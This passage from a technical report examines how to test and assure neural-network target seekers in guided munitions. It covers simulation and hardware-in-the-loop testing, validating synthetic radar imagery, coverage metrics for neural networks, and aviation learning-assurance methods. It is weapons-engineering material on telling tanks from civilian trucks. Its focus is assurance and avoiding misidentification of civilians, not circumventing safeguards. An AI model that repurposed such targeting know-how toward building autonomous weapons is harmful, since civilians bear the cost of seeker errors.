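The zero-error formula does not depend on how the seeker reaches its decision, so twenty error-free firings give the same 14% bound for neural and rule-based seekers. Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about conventional software, long before anyone proposed using a deep neural network in a munition.

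The team has to test fewer cells for the rule-based bomb, which accepts only objects between 5 and 9 metres long. Allowing for errors in the radar's measurements, an engineer can show that it will reject motorcycles, long buses and articulated lorries, even models that nobody has tested. If that removes 8 of the 20 kinds of vehicle, 120 cells remain, and the number of trials needed for a 1% bound falls from 59,800 to 35,880. Similar analysis of how a signal changes with height or angle can remove more cells.

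Littlewood and Strigini would allow this only for very simple logic. They argued that engineers cannot assume continuity when validating software, because failures result from unexpected combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. A single length limit is simple enough to avoid this objection, but a seeker with thousands of lines of interacting rules might not be. Zhao and colleagues consider machine learning even harder, since it rules out most established methods of assurance and leaves assessors more dependent on operational testing.

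A developer could recover part of the advantage by applying the length rule after the neural classifier. The bomb would then attack only objects that both accepted, so it would spare a long bus whatever score the network gave it. This holds even if the two make related errors, because a second condition can only reduce the number of objects that the bomb attacks. The rule would not exclude a farm truck 7 metres long, so the team would still need as many trials as before for vehicles of that size.

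## Simulation and synthetic imagery as test evidence

A programme that needs thousands of trials but can afford only a few dozen drops usually turns to simulation. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, tests real missile guidance systems with simulated motors and warheads, and can run thousands of test cycles for less than the cost of one live test. Armed forces have long accepted such runs as evidence for rule-based seekers after checking the simulation against real flights, but this check is much harder with a neural classifier.

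### Flying a seeker indoors

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real seeker operates in a laboratory while a computer simulates the rest of the weapon and its surroundings. A scene generator calculates what the sensor would detect from the weapon's current position. For an infrared seeker, a projector made of tiny heated elements can display that scene in infrared, while a motion table tilts the seeker as flight would. When the seeker issues a steering command, the computer calculates how the weapon would move and generates the next scene. This repeats many times a second until the simulated weapon reaches the ground.

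The Air Force Research Laboratory uses more than 20,000 square feet for this work. AFRL (2023) lists about 70 staff, five motion simulators, a radio-frequency chamber, and target simulators for infrared, radar, visible light and lasers.

An all-digital simulation replaces the seeker with a software model of it. Engineers can run many copies at once, but the model reproduces only the faults they know about. Detail also takes time to compute, and according to GTRI, the path and heat signature of a complex ballistic target can take days.

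### The Army's BAT simulation

*An Example of Simulation Use in Army Weapon System Development* (Kissell, 1999) describes how the US Army simulated an improved version of BAT, a submunition that searches for armoured vehicles after a missile releases it. One missile with 13 of the original submunitions cost about $2.1 million, not counting flight tests. The improved seeker combined an infrared camera with a radar. Its software gave each infrared detection a threshold score, so at least that stage resembled the older rule-based designs.

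The Army had to choose between two seeker designs before the weapon was ready for flight tests. Funding cuts delayed the hardware-in-the-loop rig, so the Army had to rely on an all-digital simulation of the flight from release to impact. It worked as follows:

1. **Scene.** The software drew an infrared view of terrain and vehicles from the submunition's position, along with a matching radar picture.
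2. **Seeker.** The seeker developer's own model processed both pictures, searched for targets and chose an aim point.
3. **Flight.** A flight model calculated the submunition's movement and rotation, which determined the next view.
4. **Repetition.** The team ran Monte Carlo sets, which are repeated runs with small errors drawn at random, such as sensor noise and misalignment.

To validate the simulation, the team recreated a real test in 100 runs, keeping the wind, release conditions and targets the same and varying only the errors. The team considered the simulation valid for that test if the real measurements fell within one standard deviation of the simulated average about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Otherwise, the team looked for the faulty model and corrected it.

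A set like this amounts to 100 attempts at one scene, so it suits a comparison with one flight but helps little in predicting how the seeker would respond to 100 different trucks.

When Kissell wrote, the improved submunition had not yet flown freely, so the team could compare the simulation only with bench tests and captive flights. The simulation's probability of detection and number of false targets per unit area both matched the captive flights within an acceptable margin, though Kissell gives no figures. The team still planned to add individual trees, buildings and burning vehicles to the scenes, all obvious sources of false alarms. The early match is therefore weak evidence about the false-alarm rate in a village or on a battlefield.

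The Army had already learned from Javelin, an anti-tank missile, that a simulated scene can be too simple to test a tracker properly. An earlier simulation showed the target as a featureless hot spot, but Javelin's tracker looked for features. Detailed synthetic images brought the results much closer to those of flight tests. Kissell warns that soldiers can be killed if a model makes a weapon look better than it is.

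### Why accreditation does not carry over

Javelin's engineers knew that their tracker used features, so they knew what the simulated scene had to contain. The developers of a neural classifier usually can't list everything it responds to.

Accreditation is an official finding that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The Department of Defense says that a simulation accredited for conventional software needs further validation before it can be used for machine learning. A learned model may respond to fine detail in the data that people and traditional software ignore. The department warns that this validation can be slow and expensive, and may not succeed.

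For example, suppose a simulated radar image has a faint flaw that makes cells alternately 1 unit too bright and 1 unit too dark. The invented glide bomb's brightness test compared a cell of 42 with a ring that had an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, which gave a result of 6. The flaw shifts the cell by 1 and raises the ring's standard deviation to about 5.1, but barely changes its average. The result is still at least about 5.7, well above the threshold of 4.

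A neural network can react much more strongly to the flaw. Suppose its first layer computes a weighted sum of 100 cells, with weights that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. Brightness shared by all the cells cancels out, but the flaw adds up to 10. Few trained networks would match the flaw this exactly, but a simulation team that had checked only average brightness and contrast would have no reason to look for it.

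The department also notes that small errors in the timing of sensor data can change a network's behaviour, and that running its software on a different processor can hide important failures. To avoid this, the government has to buy the rights to the software and keep people who can use it. Getting data from the manufacturer can be a problem even for a conventional simulator. DOT&E reports that Air Force testers could not accredit a StormBreaker simulator for cybersecurity tests because they did not get the necessary data from Raytheon within the available time and budget.

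A simulation can also be good for one purpose and poor for another. *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation* (Henry, 2005) describes trials of SLAM ER, a Navy missile that a pilot guides by watching its infrared video. Simulation gave useful data on how fast the seeker scanned. It did not show whether pilots could identify the target, because the simulators did not reproduce the pilot's controls and workload well enough.

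### Comparing errors on paired scenes

A test team could start validating rendered scenes for a neural classifier with captive flights. It would fly the seeker over surveyed vehicles, record the angle, weather and ground for every image, and render matching scenes. The team would then run the same version of the network on both images in each pair and compare its decisions, because the network may classify two images differently even when they look identical to an analyst.

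Matching the overall error rate is not enough either. The table shows invented results for 1,000 scenes with trucks, using two different renderers.

| | Renderer A | Renderer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks called tanks in real images | 20 | 20 |
| Trucks called tanks in rendered images | 20 | 20 |
| Same truck wrong in both | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong only in the real image | 2 | 19 |

Both renderers reproduce the 2% misidentification rate exactly, so both would pass a comparison of overall rates like the one the Army made for BAT. But engineers relying on renderer B would investigate the wrong trucks, because only renderer A shows which ones are misidentified. B's overall rate could also stop matching if the mix of vehicles changed.

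The team should compare the network's scores as well as its errors, because errors are rare. If a truck scores 0.75 for "tank" in the real image and 0.30 in the rendered one, both scores fall below an attack threshold of 0.8 and neither counts as an error. But the score from the rendered image doesn't show how close the seeker came to attacking the truck in the real one.

SAMPLE, the Air Force collection of paired measured and simulated radar images, could be used to check simulation as a test tool, but the experiments on it used the simulated images for training. The wide differences that Melzer and colleagues found between networks are therefore evidence about training data and only indirect evidence about testing. They suggest that the same simulated images can work well for one network but not for another, so a test team should repeat the comparison of measured and simulated images on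 its stored pairs for each network and after each retraining.

The pairs validate the renderer only for the conditions in which the team flew. The Department of Defense cautions that its methods for validating a simulation with little live data do not work where there is no live data and the system may behave in a highly nonlinear way. Physical arguments can fill such a gap for a rule based on brightness or length, but they rarely apply to a neural network.

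StormBreaker's simulation still had gaps after extensive flying. In fiscal 2015, with 1,833 captive target runs complete, DOT&E expected the validation to finish by the end of that year. Raytheon released its validation report in July 2017. Two years later, the Air Force had granted only initial accreditation, and DOT&E judged the model adequate for the flight motions tested so far, a finding that did not cover what the seeker recognises. The simulation had data on older small boats but none on modern ones, so more simulation runs could not have shown how the seeker would perform against a modern boat.

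### When training and test images share a renderer

Simulation is riskier as evidence when the developer has also used it for training. Suppose a renderer always draws tanks with clean wheels, which produce a sharp bright point in the radar image. The network learns to look for that point. New test images from the same renderer contain it too, so the network scores 99% on them, however many are used, but misses real tanks covered in mud.

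Rule-based programmes had a milder version of this problem. The Army used the BAT simulation both to develop and to assess the seeker's algorithms, and it shared component models among its simulations to save money and keep the results comparable. Two of those simulations could therefore agree even if a model they shared was wrong.

Held-out real images, where they exist, can expose shared errors. Camus and colleagues, for example, could see the errors of their simulation-trained classifier because they had measured images to test it on. But if developers adjust the renderer to improve the score on held-out images, they need new images for testing.

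Synthetic images are hardest to validate for foreign military vehicles, because real images of them are scarce. A team can render its own army's tanks and compare them with measurements, which tests how well the renderer handles ground, weather and sensor noise, but not whether the foreign tank's armour was modelled correctly. A second renderer written by another team would catch some mistakes, but both teams may work from the same photographs of the tank and so make the same errors.

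Civilian vehicles are much easier to obtain than tanks, so a programme could measure misidentification on real trucks and tractors and use simulation mainly to estimate the probability of detection. If that estimate is wrong, the usual result is a missed tank, which is bad for the attacker but less dangerous to people nearby than misidentifying a civilian vehicle.

If all the tank images are rendered and all the truck images are real, a network can get a perfect score by telling rendered images from real ones. The team can check for this by adding rendered trucks and real images of whatever tanks it can get.

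### Combining evidence of different fidelity

Fidelity is the level of detail and accuracy with which a test reproduces the weapon and its surroundings. A programme normally has evidence at several levels:

| Test | Real parts | Simulated or missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, on rendered images | Network | Sensor, flight and scene |
| All-digital flight | Flight software, if available | Sensor, flight and scene |
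| Hardware-in-the-loop | Seeker and its computer | Flight and scene |
| Captive flight | Seeker, ground and vehicles | Release and final dive |
| Live drop | Whole weapon | None |

The Department of Defense suggests building simulations of increasing fidelity and using the higher-fidelity ones to check the assumptions of the simpler ones. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) propose treating all such results as one "body of evidence" that grows from early development to service. They want programmes to document the fidelity of every test, measure how the tests differ and how much those differences affect performance, and then combine the results mathematically.

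Their example is a system that detects and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. A map of its mistakes shows most missed or incorrect detections occurred near the edges of the picture. A contractor could give government testers a summary like this without handing over proprietary data, and the testers could then place more targets near the edges.

To represent different levels of fidelity, Seif and colleagues used original and blurred copies of the same video, and footage from drones with better and worse cameras. They also compared performance on video-game scenes and war footage. Blurring is easy to control, but it doesn't change the vehicle or the ground, which are harder to simulate. The team leaves the method of combining the results to future work and suggests adapting techniques from fields such as materials design.

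Simple arithmetic already sets a limit on what such a method could achieve. For the same mix of scenes:

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + share of scenes with an error only in the real image

Suppose the glide bomb's network makes no errors in a million rendered scenes, and the team also has 299 random pairs in which neither image produced an error. The simulated error rate is close to zero, but 299 pairs only bound the last term at 1%, with 95% confidence, so the real error rate could still be close to 1%. The 299 real images alone would have given the same bound. To claim a lower error rate, the team needs more real pairs or a physical reason to trust the renderer in conditions between those the pairs cover.

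Simulation is more valuable for finding failures. The Department of Defense quotes a Defense Science Board study that recommends using simulation to explore thousands of cases, then real-world tests to check whether the extreme cases match. If the network attacks a rendered tractor in low winter sun, a captive flight over a real tractor can show whether the fault is in the network or the renderer. When simulation is used this way, a poor renderer wastes some flights but does not lead the team to mistake simulated success for real success.

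Work on digital test ranges is at an early stage. *2025 AI in T&E Forum* (Sabile, 2025) describes a March 2025 meeting in Washington where companies and universities presented Pentagon officials with ideas for using AI on test ranges. Participants also worked with the Pentagon's test offices on a paper about digital twins. These are plans and proposals, with no measured results for a seeker. A digital range would be most useful for neural seekers if test teams surveyed the ground and vehicles on every captive flight and stored the results with the sensor data, because each flight would then supply new pairs.

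## Coverage metrics for learned models

Simulation can supply a million test scenes, but a test team must still judge whether they are varied enough. Software engineers judge this with coverage metrics, which measure how much of a program, or of its possible inputs, a set of tests has exercised. Coverage has a clear meaning for hand-written rules. For neural networks, researchers have tried counting the neurons that the tests activate and the combinations of conditions that the test images contain.

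### Coverage of a hand-written program

The simplest metric is statement coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space software standard that demands 100% statement coverage at two critical levels. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that avionics guidance calls for a stricter metric for the most critical software. This metric, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), came from NASA and requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

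Suppose the rule-based glide bomb attacks an object only if it is 5 to 9 metres long, its brightest points return at least 30% of the power, and its match score for "tank" is at least 0.7. These three conditions have eight true-or-false combinations, but four tests are enough for full MC/DC:

| Test | Length | Power from brightest points | Match score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 m | 45% | 0.78 | Attack |
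| 2 | 12 m | 45% | 0.78 | Ignore |
| 3 | 7 m | 20% | 0.78 | Ignore |
| 4 | 7 m | 45% | 0.61 | Ignore |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each break one condition and reverse the decision. If a programmer had typed 19 metres instead of 9, the bomb would attack in test 2 and reveal the mistake. With 20 conditions of this kind, the team would need 21 tests instead of more than a million. An engineer can read the rules and write an input that reaches each branch, unless two rules conflict and make a branch unreachable.

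Full coverage does not show that 9 metres is a sensible limit, and it cannot reveal a missing rule. Even a rule-based seeker with full coverage therefore needs tests on real vehicles.

Code coverage is almost uninformative for a neural network, because it measures only which lines of code run, and what the network has learned is in its weights. The program consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative values with zero, and every image goes through all of them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports code coverage for fifteen networks built for tasks such as reading digits and steering cars. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in all fifteen, and a single input was enough for most of them.

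### Coverage inside the network

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage in neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

Take a tiny network with four neurons, whose inputs are the brightnesses of two radar cells, p and q:

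A = max(0, p − 1)

B = max(0, q − 1)

C = max(0, 2A − B)

D = max(0, A + B − 3)

Four test images give these outputs:

| Image | p | q | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If the threshold is zero, image 1 activates all four neurons, so neuron coverage reaches 100% after one test, even though that test doesn't show how the network behaves when A is off.

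Ma and colleagues introduced finer criteria. For k-multisection coverage, testers record the range of each neuron's output on the training images and divide it into k equal sections. They then count how many sections the tests reach. If A ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 4, the four images reach only the lowest two sections, so A's coverage is 50%. Neuron boundary coverage counts how many of the recorded upper and lower limits the tests exceed, so an output of 12 from A would raise this count. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

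Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, adapted MC/DC. They treated each neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. Under their sign-sign criterion, two images cover a connected pair of neurons if they meet three requirements:

- The first neuron switches on or off between the images.
- No other neuron in its layer switches.
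- The second neuron switches too.

Images 1 and 2 cover A–C and A–D, while images 3 and 4 cover B–C and B–D. The four images together give 100% coverage, but image 1 alone gives none. Covering every on-off pattern of the whole network would be stricter but is infeasible in practice. The smallest network in the team's experiments on handwritten digits had 152 neurons between input and output, which allows up to 2^152 patterns, a number with 46 digits.

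*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) compares the network's response to a test image with its responses to training images. A simple version measures surprise as the distance between two lists of neuron outputs. If a test image produces (3, 2, 4, 2) and the closest training image produced (4, 2, 6, 3), the distance is √(1 + 0 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes another version, which estimates how likely it is that the training data included a similar input. Testers can then divide the range of surprise values into bands and count how many bands their test images reach.

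### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

An engineer can look at an untested branch in a rule-based seeker and say what it does, but usually can't do this for an untested neuron. Coverage metrics for learned models are therefore useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more errors.

Early results looked promising. Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit each activated about 84 neurons and shared 74 of them, while images of two different digits shared 46, so the neurons were evidently responding to something related to the class. Ma and colleagues then added adversarial images to ordinary test sets. These contain changes, usually too small for a person to notice, that make the network give a wrong answer. For one digit-reading network, multisection coverage rose from 40% to 52% and boundary coverage from 9% to 16%. Ma and colleagues inferred that higher coverage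 might mean a better chance of finding defects.

That inference is weak because the combined sets were twice as large as the originals. Adding images can never lower these metrics, so 10,000 more ordinary images might also have raised them.

Later researchers held test-set size constant. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, for a VGG-16 network trained on small photographs. Fault-finding was measured by the share of adversarial images in each set. This share had a correlation of −0.54 with sign-sign coverage, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer images that fooled the network. None of the five other structural metrics showed even a moderate positive correlation.

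*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examines seven coverage criteria, including neuron coverage, the DeepGauge metrics and two versions of surprise coverage. Based on 210 combinations of model, criterion and test-set size, it concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reports similar results for many metrics. In response to such findings, Xie (2022) proposed a new metric in *NPC*, based on the paths of neurons that lead to a decision.

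Coverage figures also depend heavily on arbitrary settings. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues never got above 34% with ten inputs, using a threshold of 0.75. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, so a contract requiring "95% neuron coverage" would mean very little unless it also specified the threshold.

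The most recent work questions both the metrics and the ways of judging them. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a metric that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023 to fix the faults of earlier ones. For a single neuron, the metric is the variance of the outputs, so adding tests can lower coverage. Two images with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

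Yuan and colleagues avoided such falls by ignoring any image that would lower the score, which made the score depend on the order of the images. In the example, starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was as much as 10.4% below the highest. A contractor could therefore improve its score by reordering the images.

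Kim and colleagues also object that researchers have mostly used adversarial images to stand for faults. A team testing a seeker would worry more about the network calling an ordinary tractor a tank. Kim and colleagues instead made 101 copies of a network with artificial faults like those that developers introduce by mistake. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faults. Images with slight changes that did not alter the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it undermines Yuan and colleagues' assumption that such images are a weaker test.

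This criticism also applies to the negative results, since the correlation of −0.54 concerns adversarial images too. Nobody in this literature has shown that a structural metric predicts a radar classifier's ordinary errors, though one might. An authority needs such evidence before it can use a metric as a pass mark.

The techniques are more useful for finding failures. A team could sort its captive-carry recordings by surprise and label the strangest ones first. It could also use the search by Pei and colleagues, which alters an image until networks trained for the same task disagree about it, so nobody has to label the image beforehand. On a laptop, the search found about one such image a second. One was a slightly darkened road scene that made a driving network steer into a guardrail. When the search was also set to raise neuron coverage, it found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements on handwritten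 digits, but the images differed more from the originals.

### Counting conditions instead of neurons

Combinatorial coverage ignores the inside of the network. Testers list the factors that might matter, divide each into levels and count the combinations of levels in their images. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as follows:

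t-way coverage = combinations of t levels in the data / valid combinations of t levels

Suppose the glide bomb's team chooses five factors with four levels each:

- **Vehicle:** tank, farm truck, tractor or bus.
- **Look-down angle:** 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees.
- **Ground:** field, woodland, sand or town.
- **Weather:** clear, rain, fog or snow.
- **Concealment:** none, netting, trees or a wall.

There are 4^5, or 1,024, full combinations. But there are only ten ways to choose two factors, and each choice has 16 pairs of levels, so the total is 160 pairs. One test includes ten of them, such as "tractor in snow" and "snow at 60 degrees". A well-designed plan can therefore cover every pair in 16 tests, much like the fractional designs for live drops. The same plan covers far fewer of the larger combinations:

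| Levels combined | Possible combinations | Covered by the 16 tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| 3 | 640 | 160 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 80 | 6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |

If the network mistakes a tractor for a tank only in snow at 60 degrees, the plan has a one in four chance of including that combination. A combination also counts as covered after a single image, but even a 10% upper bound on the error rate requires 29 error-free trials.

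A related measure compares two sets of data with each other:

set-difference coverage = combinations in the test data but not in the training data / combinations in the test data

The measure is 0 if training included every combination in the test data and 1 if it included none. A team can replace the test data with images from the area where the weapon will operate to see which conditions were missing from training. Because the measure counts distinct combinations and not how often each occurs, a value of 5% could mean that the missing combinations appear in one encounter in a thousand or in most encounters.

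In Shaya's experiment with missing angles, every vehicle type and every angle appeared in training, so a check of single factors would have found no gap. But ten of the 40 vehicle types had no training images at 60 degrees. A check of pairs of vehicle type and angle would have found 10 of the 80 missing, a set-difference coverage of 12.5% for a test with every type at both angles. The network scored only 9% on those 10 pairs.

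The size of the coverage gap would have been a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy, though. Accuracy on the same ten types was higher when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees, even though 40 of the 80 pairs were then missing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which data with greater coverage produced a better model, which may be true on average but was not true for these ten types.

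In its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2024) lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers should use. It also calls for independent test sets that share no images with the training data and include unfamiliar examples. Set-difference coverage is a simple way to check for unfamiliar examples, because a test set that scores 0 contains no new combinations of the listed factors.

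Testers can limit the count to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the developer claims that the system works. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers need not list every behaviour, but must be able to divide or bound the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Civil aviation regulators also tie their data requirements to such a domain. The choice of domain affects the score. If the glide bomb's test set contains no snow, it lacks 16 of the 160 pairs and has 90% coverage. Removing snow from the domain raises coverage to 100% without any new tests, which is reasonable only if something prevents crews from using the bomb in snow.

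### Factors that nobody listed

Suppose the team covers all 1,024 combinations in training and testing, but records every image with the same radar. Its coverage is 100% for combinations of any number of factors. Later, someone suspects that the network depends on a faint noise pattern specific to that radar, and adds "radar unit" as a sixth factor with two levels. The number of pairs rises from 160 to 200, and the test set contains 180 of them. Pairwise coverage falls to 90%, although the images and the network haven't changed.

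The team could not have discovered the problem from the first score, because that score depended on a list the team wrote. The same limitation applies to the MSTAR images, in which Shaya's network identified most vehicle types using only the ground in the images. A table of vehicle types, angles and turret positions would have shown many of the gaps in that collection, but it would not have included the patch of ground each vehicle stood on.

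An engineer can check the list of factors for the rule-based bomb against its code. Once the software has isolated an object, a new factor matters only if it changes the object's length, the power from its brightest points or its match score. A neural classifier has no comparable list of numbers to check.

One response is to use a model to derive the factors. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 method that compresses images into a small set of learned features and counts their combinations. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, unlike most of the structural metrics. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) describes a related approach that takes features from a learned space where different classes are further apart.

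These methods could find a factor that no engineer thought of, provided it varies in the data. They would not have found the radar's noise pattern, because it was the same in every image. To find it, the team would have to think of collecting images from a second radar.

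## Learning assurance in civil aviation

For decades, civil aviation authorities have approved aircraft software partly on evidence of how engineers wrote it. European regulators are extending this practice to neural networks under the name learning assurance, which means planned activities to show that the data, training and resulting model are fit for the intended function. Authorities want to know how developers chose their images and trained their network, which a test score does not show.

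### How airborne software earns approval

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. For the rule-based glide bomb's length limit, the chain would look like this:

1. **System requirement.** The bomb must not attack long buses or articulated lorries.
2. **Software requirement.** The software must reject any object longer than 9 metres.
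3. **Code.** One line compares the measured length with 9.
4. **Test.** The software receives an object 12 metres long and must reject it.

An auditor can also trace code back to the requirements. The developer must justify or delete any line that serves no requirement, which catches unrequested functions. The amount of evidence required depends on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

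The practice partly makes up for the limits of testing. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test could demonstrate the failure rates airliners need, so authorities accept a disciplined development process when the rate cannot be measured.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains why this does not work for machine learning. The existing approach assumes that engineers work from knowledge of the problem, design software that other people can understand, and write code that traces back to the requirements. In a neural network, training produces the detailed design from data. An auditor could fully trace the glide bomb's multiplication loops to a requirement to "run the network", but no line of code or single weight corresponds to "do not attack trucks". The auditor also cannot identify a weight that serves no purpose and ask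 the developer to delete it.

### The W-shaped process applied to a seeker

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for cockpits. Their first project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), ran from 2019 to 2020 and proposed a W-shaped development process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing, and the W adds a second V for data and training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and reports on the second project.

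Suppose the glide bomb now uses a neural classifier to tell tanks from trucks. It must work over open farmland at look-down angles of 15 to 30 degrees, in dry and wet weather. The customer wants it to detect at least 90% of tanks and misidentify no more than 0.1% of trucks.

The first step, as in ordinary system development, is to write requirements. The team specifies what the seeker must do and where, and gives the classifier its share of those requirements. For a neural classifier, these must include requirements for the data, for example at least 300 individual trucks, a third of them recorded in rain. An auditor can later check the collected data against these figures.

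**Data management.** The team collects, labels and processes the images, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and records where every image came from. The labels also need checking, because the customer's limit is so low. If 15 of the 3,000 test images labelled as trucks actually show tanks, a perfect network would appear to misidentify 0.5% of trucks, five times the limit.

**Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team chooses its performance measures, the types of network it will try, how it will choose among them and the computers it will use. The evidence is a plan written before the results. The glide bomb's team might commit to choosing the network with the fewest misidentified trucks at a detection rate of 90%. It could not then switch to overall accuracy because a network it preferred scored better on that measure.

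The team trains each candidate model, checks it on the validation set, adjusts the settings and repeats until it has selected the best one. It keeps the logs, settings and chosen weights so that another team can try to reproduce the result. It does not use the test set during training. Cima and colleagues say that the first report's wording was somewhat misleading on this point, and warn that testing several models on the test set can invalidate the performance guarantee unless the team controls this testing carefully.

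**Verification of learning.** The team runs the chosen model on the test set to estimate its performance on new data and to list its failures. The list goes to the engineers assessing safety, who could not tell from the error rate alone what the failures have in common. If the network classifies three trucks as tanks, and all three are carrying long pipes, the engineers need to know how often such trucks use the roads near a target.

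During implementation, the network moves from a large training computer to the bomb's small processor. Engineers may round its weights from 32 bits to 8, which can change its answers. A truck that scored 0.79 for "tank" on the training computer might score 0.81 in the bomb, which attacks at 0.8 or above. The team therefore documents every conversion.

**Verification of the embedded model.** Engineers measure running time and memory use on the bomb's processor, as they would for any software. They also have to show that the converted model is still as accurate as it was in the earlier test. The simplest way is to rerun the whole test set on that processor and compare the decisions with the original model's, image by image, as with paired real and rendered scenes.

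**Independent verification of data and learning.** Finally, reviewers check that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements. For example, the collection might contain 100 trucks in rain, as required, but all 100 might be in the training set, leaving none to test the wet-weather requirement. Ordinary system testing follows, including flight and drop tests.

The process replaces the trace from requirement to code with a trace from requirement to data to test result. This evidence is useful but weaker. It can show that the team collected images of wet trucks, labelled them correctly and tested on them, but not that the network relies on the truck's own features to recognise it. A team could follow every step with the MSTAR images and still produce a network that relies on the ground around the vehicle, unless someone required different ground in the test set.

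The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers similar stages, from safety requirements to deployment. It puts more weight on the safety case, a written argument that connects each claim about the model to its evidence. Under AMLAS, the glide bomb's team would also have to argue that 100 wet trucks were enough. The two methods are compatible, so a weapons authority could reasonably ask for both.

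### Generalisation bounds

The first CoDANN project also investigated generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on data it has not seen. Learning theory offers a mathematical guarantee, called a generalisation bound. In its simplest form, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

The true error is the share of all the images the model might receive that it would get wrong. The training error is the share it gets wrong among the N training images, which must be independent random draws from the same mix. M is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The square root is the margin the team has to add to the training error.

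M matters because a developer who can choose among many models is more likely to find one that fits the training images by luck. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 5.5 million. The table sets δ at 5%.

| What the developer chooses | ln M | Margin with 100,000 images | Images needed for a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hand-written thresholds of 8 bits each | 17 | 1.0% | 98,000 |
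| A network with 10,000 weights | 55,000 | 53% | 277 million |
| A network with 1 million weights | 5.5 million | 527% | 28 billion |
| Nothing (a finished model on new test images) | 0 | 0.4% | 15,000 |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a margin of 527% is worthless. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible setting of the weights, including settings that memorise the training images and fail on everything else. Training may rarely produce such networks, but the formula does not account for this. Some tighter bounds take more account of how training works, but it is still hard to get useful ones for large networks.

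The same formula gives a useful answer for the three thresholds, one of the few cases where a mathematical result directly favours the rule-based seeker. An engineer can tune them on 100,000 images and be fairly sure that the error rate on similar images will be within a percentage point of the rate measured during tuning.

The last row shows why the W-shaped process protects the test set. Once the weights are fixed, M is 1, and the size of the network no longer matters. The 15,000 images give a 1% margin whatever the measured error rate. If there are no errors in the test, the zero-error formula gives the same limit with only 299 images.

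Like the zero-error formula, these figures do not hold if the seeker encounters a different mix of vehicles. Cima and colleagues say that matching the inputs in use to those identified during development is "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. They therefore include detecting unfamiliar inputs in the safety assessment. A seeker may encounter unfamiliar weather, as an airliner's camera may, but it can also encounter a tank that its crew has camouflaged with branches.

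### Standards and approvals in late 2026

Industry has not finished its standard for applying all this. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one document, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a guide to example applications to follow in mid-2027.

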